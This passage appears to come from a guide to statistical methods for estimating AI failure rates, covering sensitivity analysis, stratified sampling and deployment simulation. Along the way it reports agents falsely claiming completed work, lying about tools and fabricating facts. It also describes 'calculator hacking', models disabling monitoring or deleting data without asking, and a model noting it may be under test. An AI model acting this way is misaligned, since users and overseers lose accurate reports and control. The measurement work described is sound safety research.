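Borrowing $\rho$ from an earlier election worked much better. Chooi corrected the 2024 estimates using the average correlation from 2016, and the typical error fell from 13 points to 5. This worked because the correlation was similar in the two elections, both of which Trump ran in. Evaluators who had learned an earlier model's true rate could try the same correction, but they would have to assume that the suite misses the new model's failures to the same degree as it missed the earlier model's.

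### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Without a previous value of $\rho$, evaluators can use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change a conclusion. People can then judge whether such a cause is likely to exist.

Take the suite from the example of tool errors, which gave an estimate of 1.35% after weighting by task type. Suppose the company would delay its release if the true rate were above 3%. By the bias formula given earlier, a hidden cause must account for the missing 1.65 points. If it has the same effect and the same imbalance in every stratum, its effect on the failure rate times the difference between its share of use and its share of the suite must equal 1.65 points:

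| The cause raises the failure rate by | To pass 3%, it must be more common in use than in the suite by |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 33 points |
| 10 points | 16.5 points |
| 30 points | 5.5 points |
| 90 points | 1.8 points |

To produce this much error, a weak cause would have to be almost absent from the suite but present in a third of real use, and evaluators would probably notice that. A cause that adds 90 points could produce the same error while affecting fewer than one session in fifty. In the example, tool errors add 29 points and are 10.8 points more common in real use than in the weighted suite, which is nearly twice the difference needed.

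Evaluators can make the calculation more specific when they have measured the cause in the tests but not in use. Hartman and Huang show this with the Michigan poll from October 2020. In the weighted sample, 67% of respondents said they were following the election very closely, but nobody knew the share among all voters. Hartman and Huang reweighted the poll for every possible share from 0% to 100%. Joe Biden's estimated lead hardly changed, so they concluded that weighting by interest in the election was unnecessary.

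Tool errors would give a very different result. In the example, the rate of false reports is 1% without a tool error and 30% with one, so the overall rate exceeds 3% if tools fail in more than about 7% of real sessions. Evaluators with no access to usage logs could publish that threshold, and the company could check it against its logs. The evaluators would also have to say that the 30% comes from only about 17 test sessions, so the threshold could be anywhere from about 4% to 16%.

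### Using known variables as a yardstick

Hartman and Huang also have a method for causes that nobody has measured at all. It compares the weights $w$ that the researchers used with the ideal weights they would have used if they had known the hidden cause. If $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two, the bias is

$$\rho_{\varepsilon,Y}\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(Y)\,\mathrm{var}(w)\,\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}}$$

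$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the ideal weights that comes from $\varepsilon$, and it is large when the hidden cause is badly out of balance. The correlation $\rho_{\varepsilon,Y}$ is strong when the cases with the wrong weights also have unusual outcomes. Researchers can calculate the two variances from the sample, but they must assume values for $R^2$ and $\rho_{\varepsilon,Y}$.

To summarize the result in one number, Hartman and Huang use a *robustness value*. This is the share of the variation in both the ideal weights and the outcome that the error in the weights must explain to change the conclusion. They calculated it for two polls, with a change in the predicted winner as the threshold:

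| | Michigan | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's estimated lead | 4.57 points | −0.37 points |
| Biden's actual lead | 2.78 points | −1.35 points |
| Robustness value | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Bias from omitting a variable like party | −1.87 points | −1.17 points |

It is hard to know whether 0.11 is reassuring, so Hartman and Huang compare the hidden cause with variables they measured. They leave one variable out, recalculate the weights, and see how much bias a hidden cause as strong as that variable would produce. The last row comes from this comparison. In North Carolina, a hidden cause about 30% as strong as party identification could have reversed the predicted winner. In Michigan, it would have to be more than twice as strong as party identification and push in the opposite direction. Both polls picked the right winner, so a prediction that a weak hidden cause could reverse can still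 be correct.

The same comparison would have given false reassurance about the tool-error suite, where the true rate is 4.48%. Leaving task type out of the weights changes the estimate by only 0.14 points, from 1.35% to 1.49%. Judging by that change, a hidden cause would have to be about 12 times as strong as task type, and act in the opposite direction, for the true rate to be even 3%. The robustness value of 0.17, which is higher than in Michigan, would also have been reassuring.

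The comparison fails because task type barely predicts false reports in the suite, so a hidden cause could easily be 12 times as strong. Hartman and Huang warn about this and decline to set a cutoff for either measure. The robustness value is also misleading here because it assumes that the cause accounts for equal shares of the variation in the ideal weights and in the outcome, while tool errors account for about 62% of the first and only 7% of the second. Hartman and Huang recommend plotting the bias for all combinations of the two shares, which would show this case. If a suite contains no failures, $\mathrm{var}(Y)$ is zero and the formula gives a bias of zero for any hidden cause, so such a suite needs different methods.

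### Do the bounds just restate the evaluators' opinions?

A skeptic can object that this analysis leaves the decisive step to judgment. No calculation can show whether a cause that adds 30 points is 5.5 points more common in use than in the suite. Evaluators who want a low number can call that difference implausible, while critics can call it likely. Hartman and Huang concede that their method can't replace knowledge of the subject and is harder to use where less theory exists, as with false completion reports.

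But the usual interval also depends on a judgment. Evaluators who report 1.35%, with an interval from 0.5% to 2.2%, are assuming that the bias from hidden causes is exactly zero. A sensitivity analysis shows how wrong that assumption can be before the conclusion changes. It can also help evaluators decide what to check. If the conclusion changes when 7% of sessions have tool errors, someone with access to the logs could check 200 random sessions for them. In the example, they would expect to find about 24 sessions with errors, which would put the share between about 8% and 17%. Checking for a tool error is much easier than checking whether the agent's report was true.

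Some evidence suggests that bounds can work even when the cause has not been identified. *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates* (Andridge, 2023) reanalyzes the Facebook and Household Pulse surveys with a method that requires only the responses and census figures. The method combines age, gender, education, race and ethnicity into one prediction of whether a person is vaccinated, then measures how far the respondents differ from the population on that prediction. A parameter $\phi$ sets how much responding depends on vaccination itself. At 0, the known variables explain everything relevant about who responds, and at 1, responding depends on vaccination and not on the prediction. The data contain no information about $\phi$, so Andridge averaged over all values between 0 and 1.

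The resulting intervals contained the CDC's figure in every wave of both surveys, while the surveys' own intervals did so only twice. They also correctly indicated that the surveys' estimates were too high. Andridge did this analysis after the true rates were known, but the method doesn't use them, so the survey teams could have published these intervals at the time. But the intervals are wide, especially when the known variables predict the outcome poorly. For the share of people reluctant to get vaccinated, they were about 30 percentage points wide in the Facebook survey and 40 in the Household Pulse.

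Andridge's method also uses the visible imbalance to estimate the hidden one. That worked for the vaccine surveys, where both imbalances made vaccination look too common. In the tool-error suite, the two bias the estimate in opposite directions. With $\phi$ at 0.5, the value Andridge recommends for a single estimate, the method would have lowered the estimate to about 1%, even further from the true 4.48%.

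## How are strata and test budgets chosen in AI evaluation?

Evaluators can't remove the bias from causes they haven't recorded, but they can use the variables they have recorded to get a more precise estimate from the same number of tests. To do this, they decide before testing how many tests each stratum gets:

1. Choose variables that probably predict the target behavior and whose values they know for every item in the pool.
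2. Cut the pool into strata. A variable such as session length needs cut points, ideally where the failure rate changes.
3. Divide the budget among the strata and draw items at random within each one.
4. Average the strata's failure rates using their shares of the target population, as in post-stratification.

If stratum $h$ has population share $W_h$, failure rate $p_h$ and $n_h$ tests, the variance of the resulting estimate $\hat\mu$ is

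$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}$$

The weights come from the population, so evaluators can test one stratum much more heavily than another without biasing the overall rate. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) also separates the shares that define what evaluators estimate from the shares that determine where they test.

### Four ways to spend 1,000 tests

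Suppose an agent falsely reports success on 1% of routine tasks and 30% of risky tasks, and real use is 90% routine and 10% risky. The overall rate of false reports is then 3.9%. The table compares four ways of allocating 1,000 tests, with standard errors in percentage points.

| Allocation | Routine tests | Risky tests | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, risky tasks alone | Worth how many random tests |
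|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 900 | about 100 | 0.61 | 4.6 | 1,000 |
| Proportional | 900 | 100 | 0.55 | 4.6 | 1,250 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 0.45 | 2.0 | 1,850 |
| Neyman | 661 | 339 | 0.43 | 2.5 | 2,050 |

Proportional allocation gives each stratum a share of the tests equal to its share of real use. It is more precise than a simple random sample, which might draw 80 or 120 risky tasks instead of 100. In this example, differences between the two strata account for 20% of the variance of a single random test, and proportional allocation removes that 20%.

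Equal allocation does better here because results vary much more on risky tasks than on routine ones. It's also the best choice if evaluators want to estimate every stratum's rate equally well. But with fifty strata, most of them tiny, most of the budget would go to situations that rarely occur.

*Neyman allocation* minimizes overall error by assigning tests to each stratum in proportion to $W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, its share of use times the standard deviation of its outcomes. This product is 0.9 × 0.099 = 0.090 for routine tasks and 0.1 × 0.458 = 0.046 for risky ones, so risky tasks get about a third of the tests despite making up a tenth of use. If tests differ in cost, evaluators divide each stratum's product by the square root of its cost per test. Quadrupling a stratum's cost per test therefore halves its number of tests relative to the other strata.

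Neyman allocation is optimal only for estimating one overall rate with a fixed budget. Hait replayed a comparison of two models on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The simulated evaluators kept a valid interval for every subject and stopped as soon as one model was clearly ahead overall. With each subject weighted by its number of questions, sampling in proportion to those weights took a median of 25,485 paired tests, while Neyman allocation took 32,585.

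### Guessing the failure rates

To use Neyman's rule, evaluators need the failure rates that the tests are supposed to find, so they have to guess. A moderately wrong guess does little harm. If they guess that risky tasks fail 10% of the time when the true rate is 30%, they run 251 risky tests instead of 339, and the standard error rises only from 0.43 to 0.44.

A badly wrong guess about failure rates can waste most of the test budget. For example, if evaluators expect failures in 5% of routine tasks and 0.1% of risky ones, they run just 16 risky tests. The standard error is then 1.18 points, almost twice that of a simple random sample.

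A small pilot can also mislead evaluators. If they first run 50 tests in each stratum, there is a 61% chance that the routine tests contain no failures. In that case, the rule assigns no more tests to the routine stratum because its outcomes appear not to vary. If the other 900 tests all go to risky tasks, the evaluators would typically report a failure rate of 3.0%, with an interval from 2.7% to 3.3%, when the true rate is 3.9%. Setting a minimum number of tests for every stratum, or mixing the learned allocation with the proportional one, makes this mistake less likely.

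### Strata from predicted performance

The most direct way to find strata with different failure rates is to predict each item's result. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) did this for CLIP, a model that matches images to text, in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. They had many images but could get correct labels for only a few, often around 100. They estimated the probability that CLIP had classified each image correctly, using either its own confidence or that of a larger version. They then used k-means, a clustering algorithm, to group images with similar estimates into ten strata, and sampled from each stratum in proportion to its size.

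Stratified sampling saved the most labels on CIFAR-10, a set of images of everyday objects and animals, where it needed about a tenth as many as simple random sampling for the same precision. It saved none on frames from a simulated maze. Strata based on predicted performance worked better than strata of similar-looking images, and the larger model's predictions worked better than CLIP's own.

A tenfold gain from proportional allocation requires strata that explain 90% of the variation in results, which is much harder to achieve when the behavior is rare. In the example above, the failure rate in one stratum is thirty times the rate in the other, yet the strata explain only 20% of the variation.

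Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as the default because, with reasonably large strata, it does at least as well as simple random sampling even if the predictions are useless. Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than simple random sampling when they used the uncalibrated confidence scores. After they calibrated the larger model's scores, so that answers with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time, Neyman allocation consistently did at least as well as simple random sampling.

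The allocation of tests made a large difference in a similar experiment on text. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) tested DistilBERT, a small language model, on classifying reviews as positive or negative. With 200 tests, a stratified method based on the model's confidence or uncertainty estimated accuracy less well than simple random sampling, but it found 70 to 79 failures on average, compared with 16 to 23 for the random sample.

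DistilBERT was right about 90% of the time, so finding that many failures suggests that most of the tests went to reviews it was unsure about, leaving few for the confident answers that probably made up most of the data. This allocation suits a search for failures but not an estimate of their rate. DeepEST, an adaptive method in the same study, was a reasonable compromise, finding 36 to 76 failures and estimating accuracy better than the stratified method did.

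### When an automatic grader scores everything

Evaluators of language models often have a cheap automatic grader, usually another language model, and a limited budget for human labels. They can use the grader's scores to form strata, to correct the final estimate, or both.

Correcting the estimate means taking the grader's average over all items and adjusting it by the errors that people find in a sample. If the grader flags 3% of 10,000 sessions, and human checks of 500 random sessions find a rate one point higher than the grader's for the same sessions, the corrected estimate is 4%. Statisticians call this *model-assisted estimation*. With strata, the formula is

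$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \sum_h W_h\,\overline{(y-g)}_h$$

where $g_i$ is the grader's score for item $i$, $y$ is the human label, and the last term averages the grader's errors in each stratum's checked sample. Because the checked items are a random sample, the estimate is right on average even if the grader is bad, though a bad grader makes it noisier.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how much each use of the scores helps. They took datasets in which people had already labeled every item, hid the labels, and revealed a quarter of them according to each method. The labels recorded either which of two chatbot answers people preferred or whether cited evidence supported the answers of 19 question-answering systems.

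Sorting items into ten strata by score and sampling from each stratum in proportion to its size gave most of the benefit. Without these strata, the squared error was 1.07 to 1.62 times as high on the preference data, and almost three times as high for one question-answering system. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores among the items, the advantage disappeared, so the advantage came from the information in the scores.

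After stratification, even the best possible linear correction, calculated from the complete labels, reduced the squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%. Without score strata, a fitted correction reduced it by 5% to 38% on the preference data. Stratifying and correcting mostly use the same information, so evaluators who have done one shouldn't expect the full benefit of the other.

Unequal allocation had much less predictable effects. Liu and colleagues gave more labels to strata where the automatic scores implied more uncertainty about the human label. This reduced the error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, by as much as 49.5%, but increased it by 71.7% for one system. The method had cut that system's highest-scoring stratum from 25 labels to 5 because the automatic scores implied that the evidence almost certainly supported the answers. People agreed for only 77% of them.

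Learning the allocation from a pilot also gave mixed results. A cautious version, which blended the learned allocation with the score-based one, improved estimates for 17 of the 19 systems but for only one of eight comparisons on the preference data. Its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time for the question-answering systems.

When human checks are used to correct a grader's scores, the most useful strata may be different. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, studied trials in which a language model scores essays and people check some of the scores. They show that strata should group documents on which the grader makes similar errors, whether or not the true scores are similar. They assign human checks by a version of Neyman's rule that uses the variation in the grader's errors instead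 of the variation in outcomes. In their simulations, stratifying consistently improved precision when those errors followed a pattern. For example, if a grader misses most false completion reports in long sessions but few in short ones, session length is a good basis for stratifying human checks, even if the agent misreports equally often in both.

### Strata from difficulty, topic and length

Evaluators also use strata to correct for items lost from a suite. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used language models to rewrite benchmark questions in the voices of different characters, such as an elderly person from a small town. Some rewrites failed because the model refused or dropped a fact needed for the answer. If hard questions fail more often, the remaining set is easier than the original. Truong and colleagues therefore sorted the original questions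 into ten strata by how well ten models had answered them, and weighted the remaining questions to match the original mix of difficulty.

This use of strata is meant to correct a bias, not to save tests. It restores the original benchmark's mix of difficulty, which may differ from the mix in real use. The study also found that accuracy varied with writing style, which strata based on topic or difficulty would miss. On a set of commonsense questions, the model Qwen-3-32b scored 78% for the writing styles that models handled best and 73% for those they handled worst.

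Strata can also guide the writing of new tests. In *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026), a language model writes test items for a given application. The system crosses attributes such as difficulty, topic and input length, and guarantees each of the $|\mathcal{S}|$ combinations at least $\lfloor N/|\mathcal{S}| \rfloor$ of the $N$ items. This nearly equal allocation suits a search for weaknesses. CoEval's overall score for a model can give more weight to items that separate the models well, but it doesn't weight items by how common they are in use.

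The guarantee also disappears when the suite is small. One of CoEval's examples has 40 items about drug interactions, which vary by severity, mechanism and type of patient. If each attribute had four values, there would be 64 combinations for 40 items, so the guaranteed minimum would be zero.

Apartsin and Aperstein report that weighting the items and automatic judges in CoEval raised the rank correlation between its rankings of 13 models and the correct order from 0.88 to 0.95. Because the improvement came from this weighting, it isn't evidence that the strata helped.

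### Shrinking a benchmark

When many models have already taken the same benchmark, evaluators can use those results to choose a small part of it for the next model. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used results from 395 models and *item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing, to estimate what abilities each question requires and how much of them each model has. They grouped similar questions, picked one from each group, and weighted it by the size of the group. Using 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions and the statistical model, they estimated a new model's full score to within about two percentage points on average.

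The method assumes that new models succeed and fail in roughly the same patterns as old ones. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for a model that gets easy questions wrong but hard ones right.

*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) weakens this assumption. Its method also predicts a new model's results from those of earlier models, but it chooses the questions one at a time and updates its predictions after each answer. It then uses the actual results to correct the predicted average, so with enough questions the confidence interval is valid even if the predictions are poor. In the best cases, the method was as precise as a random sample five times as large.

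They also show that, in an idealized case, the best probability of picking a question is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the chance that the model answers it correctly. This is Neyman's rule with each question treated as its own stratum.

### Precise about the pool, silent about use

All of these methods reduce the testing needed to estimate the result on a given pool of items, but they don't make the pool resemble real use. Wu and colleagues say that benchmarks often include adversarial and unusual cases and need not represent what users ask, so they estimate accuracy only on the fixed set of questions.

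Suppose the evaluators in the 1,000-test example used their pool to estimate that 10% of tasks are risky, when the share in real use is 30%. The true rate is then 9.7%, but all four allocations still give about 3.9%, and Neyman allocation gives it with the narrowest interval. If the evaluators learn the correct share, they can reweight their existing results. If the risky tasks in the pool are themselves unrepresentative, however, they need a new pool drawn from real traffic.

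Changing the weights doesn't always change how models rank. Hait scored 15 models on MMLU with three sets of weights: equal weight for every subject, equal weight for every question, and double weight for science and mathematics. The best model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 79.7%, 79.6% and 77.6%, and the order of all 15 models stayed the same.

This is weak evidence that rankings don't depend on the choice of weights, because the three sets of weights are deliberately similar, as Hait notes. The best model also beat the runner-up in all 57 subjects, so no weighting of subjects could have reversed their order.

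When agents fail on different kinds of tasks, their ranking can depend on how common each kind is. Suppose a second agent misreports 3% of routine tasks and 15% of risky ones. If risky tasks make up 10% of use, its overall rate is 4.2%, slightly higher than the first agent's 3.9%. If they make up 30%, its rate is 6.6%, well below the first agent's 9.7%. The order reverses at about 12%, so evaluators who don't know the share of risky tasks can't tell which agent is more honest.

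### When most cells are empty

Crossing ten recorded variables with three levels each gives 59,049 (3¹⁰) cells, so a suite of 1,000 tests would leave at least 98% of them empty.

Crossing variables can leave too few labels in each stratum. Liu and colleagues divided examples into ten score groups, which made 40 strata in a dataset with four kinds of task. With 100 labels, 30 of those strata got only two labels each, and using five score groups gave a more accurate estimate. Truong and colleagues avoided this problem by adding one personal attribute to a character at a time. With four attributes of three values each, this made 12 versions of each character instead of 81, but they couldn't see how the attributes combine.

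Another remedy is to merge cells with similar predicted failure rates, even if their tasks look nothing alike. Merging such cells adds little error, according to the bias formula given earlier. Fogliato and colleagues' method effectively does this, since it reduces everything known about an item to one prediction and then forms ten groups from those predictions.

*Multilevel regression with post-stratification* keeps all the cells but doesn't estimate each one separately. Evaluators first fit a model in which the log-odds of failure in cell $c$ are a baseline plus one effect for each variable:

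$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = \alpha + \sum_{v=1}^{10} a_{v,\ell_v(c)}, \qquad a_{v,\ell} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_v^2)$$

Here $\ell_v(c)$ is the level of variable $v$ in cell $c$. Evaluators estimate 30 effects instead of 59,049 separate rates. The model predicts a rate for every cell, including the empty ones, and the evaluators average these predictions, weighting each cell by its share of real use. They need those shares for the full combinations of variables, which usually requires access to usage logs.

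The model is "multilevel" because it assumes that the effects of each variable's levels come from a common distribution, and it estimates that distribution's spread. This pulls estimates based on little data toward the average. As a simplified example with single cells, suppose the average failure rate is 4% and the data support giving that average as much weight as 20 tests. A cell with one failure in two tests then gets an estimate of 8% instead of its observed 50%. A cell with 100 failures in 200 tests gets 46%, because it has enough data to outweigh the average.

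The estimate for an empty cell depends entirely on the statistical model. In the earlier raking example, long coding tasks had a failure rate of 10%, compared with 1% for everything else. If a suite contained no long coding tasks, short coding and long writing would each show a 1% failure rate, so a model without interactions would predict about 1% for long coding too. Long coding makes up 40% of use, so the overall estimate would be about 1.0% when the true rate is 4.6%. Adding an interaction between length and task type wouldn't help, because the suite contains no data from which to estimate it.

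## Can evaluators sample real use instead of guessing the causes?

A random sample of real sessions would have included those missing long coding tasks in roughly the right proportion, even if nobody had thought to record length or task type.

By the bias formula given earlier, a hidden cause adds error only if it is more or less common in the tests than in use. If evaluators choose real sessions at random, the choice doesn't depend on anything about the session, so every cause is on average as common in the sample as in use, including causes nobody has named. In the earlier example, the suite of 1,000 sessions contained only about 17 with tool errors and gave a rate of 1.49%, while the rate in use was 4.48%. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 120 sessions with tool errors, and 95% of such samples would give a rate between 3.2% and 5.8%.

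Any one sample still differs from the population by chance, but the usual confidence interval accounts for that. In a random sample from a population of $N$ cases, Meng's correlation $\rho$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$ in size. With 100 million conversations in the population, that is about 0.0001, a tenth of the correlation that roughly halved the estimate in the earlier example.

Sampling past sessions gives the rate of the target behavior for the model people already use, but evaluators usually want the rate for a model that nobody has used yet. They can have the new model respond to the sampled situations, a method OpenAI calls *deployment simulation*.

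### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and call this the *prefix*.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
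4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehavior, grade the new replies, and use the share that misbehave as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real replies and compare.

They tracked 20 behaviors for GPT-5.4, a model OpenAI released in March 2026. Eleven concern harmful content or conversations, such as hate, graphic violence and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine include inventing a tool's results, presenting a guess as certain, and falsely claiming to have completed a task, as in the earlier examples. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the last reply in each conversation.

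A prefix contains many of the possible causes. If a tool failed two messages ago, that failure is in the candidate model's context, just as it was in the old model's. But if a tool fails while the model is working on its reply, the failure isn't in the prefix. Random sampling can't supply it, so the replay environment has to reproduce it.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. The model was in use by then, but the team did not look at the outcomes until the next day. The outcomes come from about 700,000 conversations held between one and three weeks after release.

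The table shows some of the results as rates per 100,000 replies. The "previous rate" is the rate for GPT-5.2, the model whose conversations supplied the prefixes.

| Behavior | Previous rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have completed work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
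| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for false claims of completed work was within 9% of the actual rate, which was 0.26% of replies. This rate isn't comparable with the 1.8% of coding sessions reported earlier, because a session can contain many replies. If every reply carried the same independent risk, about 2.6% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one false claim.

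The rate of lying about tools more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. It also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall by about half, but that rate rose. Across all 20 behaviors, 12 forecasts were too low and 7 were too high.

The team preregistered the hypothesis that its forecasts would beat assuming no change, but the results did not support it. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Many rates barely moved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes "no change" hard to beat. Among the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer for 8. This result is more useful for safety decisions, but evaluators learn which rates changed that much only after the release.

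OpenAI also compared the simulation with its usual tests, called *challenging prompts*. These also come from real conversations, but staff chose them because earlier models had misbehaved in them, and they cover only the harmful-content behaviors. Among those behaviors whose actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

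These percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, pooled over three releases. The forecasts for the two earlier releases were retrospective. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. Those prompts produced no failures on that subject in any of the models, so the forecast was no change each time. Excluding these three cases narrows the gap to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. Still, the extremism result illustrates a real weakness of hand-picked suites, because the actual failure rate rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 while the suite produced no failures.

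Williams and colleagues also converted the challenging-prompt scores into predicted rates, using the relationship between scores and real rates for three earlier models. The simulation's forecasts were closer to the real rates than these predictions for 6 of 9 behaviors (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as a confirmed hypothesis, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts they registered before the release also did better than the converted scores, but by a margin that could easily be chance (p = 0.13).

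### A behavior nobody had listed

*Calculator hacking* is a good test of whether random sampling can reveal a problem that no evaluator anticipated. GPT-5.1 would open its web browser tool, use it to do arithmetic, and act as though it had searched for something. Nobody had a test for this, but when Williams and colleagues later used conversations with GPT-5.1's predecessor to simulate its release, their automated search found the behavior, so they could have caught it in advance. It was the only significant new form of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT over the period.

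For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misbehavior would occur more than about 3 times in 100,000 replies, and their search of real conversations found none. This conclusion assumes that the search detects anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for that assumption is one fairly common behavior that the search detected.

The simulation found calculator hacking but then badly misjudged how common it would be. For GPT-5.4 the actual rate was 21 times the forecast. To locate the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let $r(A \to B)$ be the rate when model $A$ replies to prefixes from model $B$'s conversations, and $r(A)$ the rate in $A$'s real use. Then

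$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The left-hand side is the forecast's error. The middle ratio is the error from using an older model's conversations. The last ratio compares a model with itself on the same kind of traffic, so it reflects only the difference between the replay environment and the real product. These two ratios can offset each other.

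Most of the large errors came from the replay environment. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error for any behavior would have been a factor of about 2.5. So the old conversations contained roughly the right mix of situations for GPT-5.4, but the replay changed how the model behaved in them. This is a measurement error, so a larger or better sample wouldn't reduce it. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replay used different software from ChatGPT to generate replies, a problem they say they have since fixed.

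In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast of a behavior's rate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times worse. OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional errors of that size make the method harder to trust, since the simulation itself may produce a predicted surge in some behavior that wouldn't occur in real use.

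The system card for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reports that OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, so that any error came from the simulated environment alone. The median error was again 1.5, and several of the gaps were too large to be chance. OpenAI had since changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against the outcomes. For GPT-5.6 Sol it therefore emphasized relative changes, comparing two simulated models instead of a simulation with real use. The comparison predicted a fall of about 30% in false claims of completed work. It cancels only distortions that affect both models equally.

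### Agents with simulated tools

Replay is much harder for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and each result depends on files, servers and services that have changed since. Evaluators can rarely rebuild them all. If they connect an unreleased model to the live systems instead, it might delete or leak data they are trying to protect.

Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, and gave the simulating model four aids:

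- the original session, so that an identical command gets an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands
- a database of past tool calls and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services

The original session matters for false completion reports because the simulator can use it to reproduce temporary outages and lost connections. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment, which gives some support to the hidden cause in the running example. A simulator in which every tool worked would leave out these failures, just as the tests did when their writers made sure everything ran.

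To measure realism, they showed a judging model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For two later models, a newer judge chose the simulated continuation about 42% of the time.

A judge's failure to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones is only indirect evidence that the rates of misbehavior agree. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 tests this more directly, and the simulated rates were similar to the real ones. OpenAI's simulation also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as disabling monitoring or deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol's use inside the company showed an increase similar to the predicted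 one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the most recent large result. On 54,218 replayed Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for actions of this severity, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two counts are independent, the reduction is between about 30% and 70%. Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks. The rate in the original tasks, which came from a mixture of models, was 0.76%.

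These tasks are not a random sample of all coding work. OpenAI could replay only tasks whose files it could restore, and tasks that touch many outside systems are presumably harder to restore. The users were also OpenAI's own employees. For these reasons, OpenAI presents the results as evidence about risks inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety in outside use.

### WildChat, the volunteers' conversations

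Evaluators outside an AI company can't sample its logs, but they can replay public conversations. *WildChat* contains a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024, from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing that researchers could publish their conversations. Because these people chose to take part, as in an opt-in poll, they may not represent users in general.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, compared this volunteer sample with real use. They drew about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had five OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each. They then graded the replies for 19 behaviors and compared the rates with those in at least about 200,000 real conversations per model. This is the closest AI counterpart to comparing the 2015 polls with the British Election Study.

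The rates agreed better than would be expected from data that old. WildChat predictions distinguished common failures from rare ones (a correlation of 0.65), and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. WildChat also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to real use, although its conversations predate that model. For the three most recent models, Williams and colleagues report that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations.

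However, the correlation is an easy test to pass because the behaviors differ in frequency by up to four orders of magnitude. Someone who knew only that fabricated facts are common and extremist propaganda is rare would already do well. Ranking the models on a single behavior is harder. For those rankings, the average rank correlation between WildChat and real use was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two GPT-5 models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

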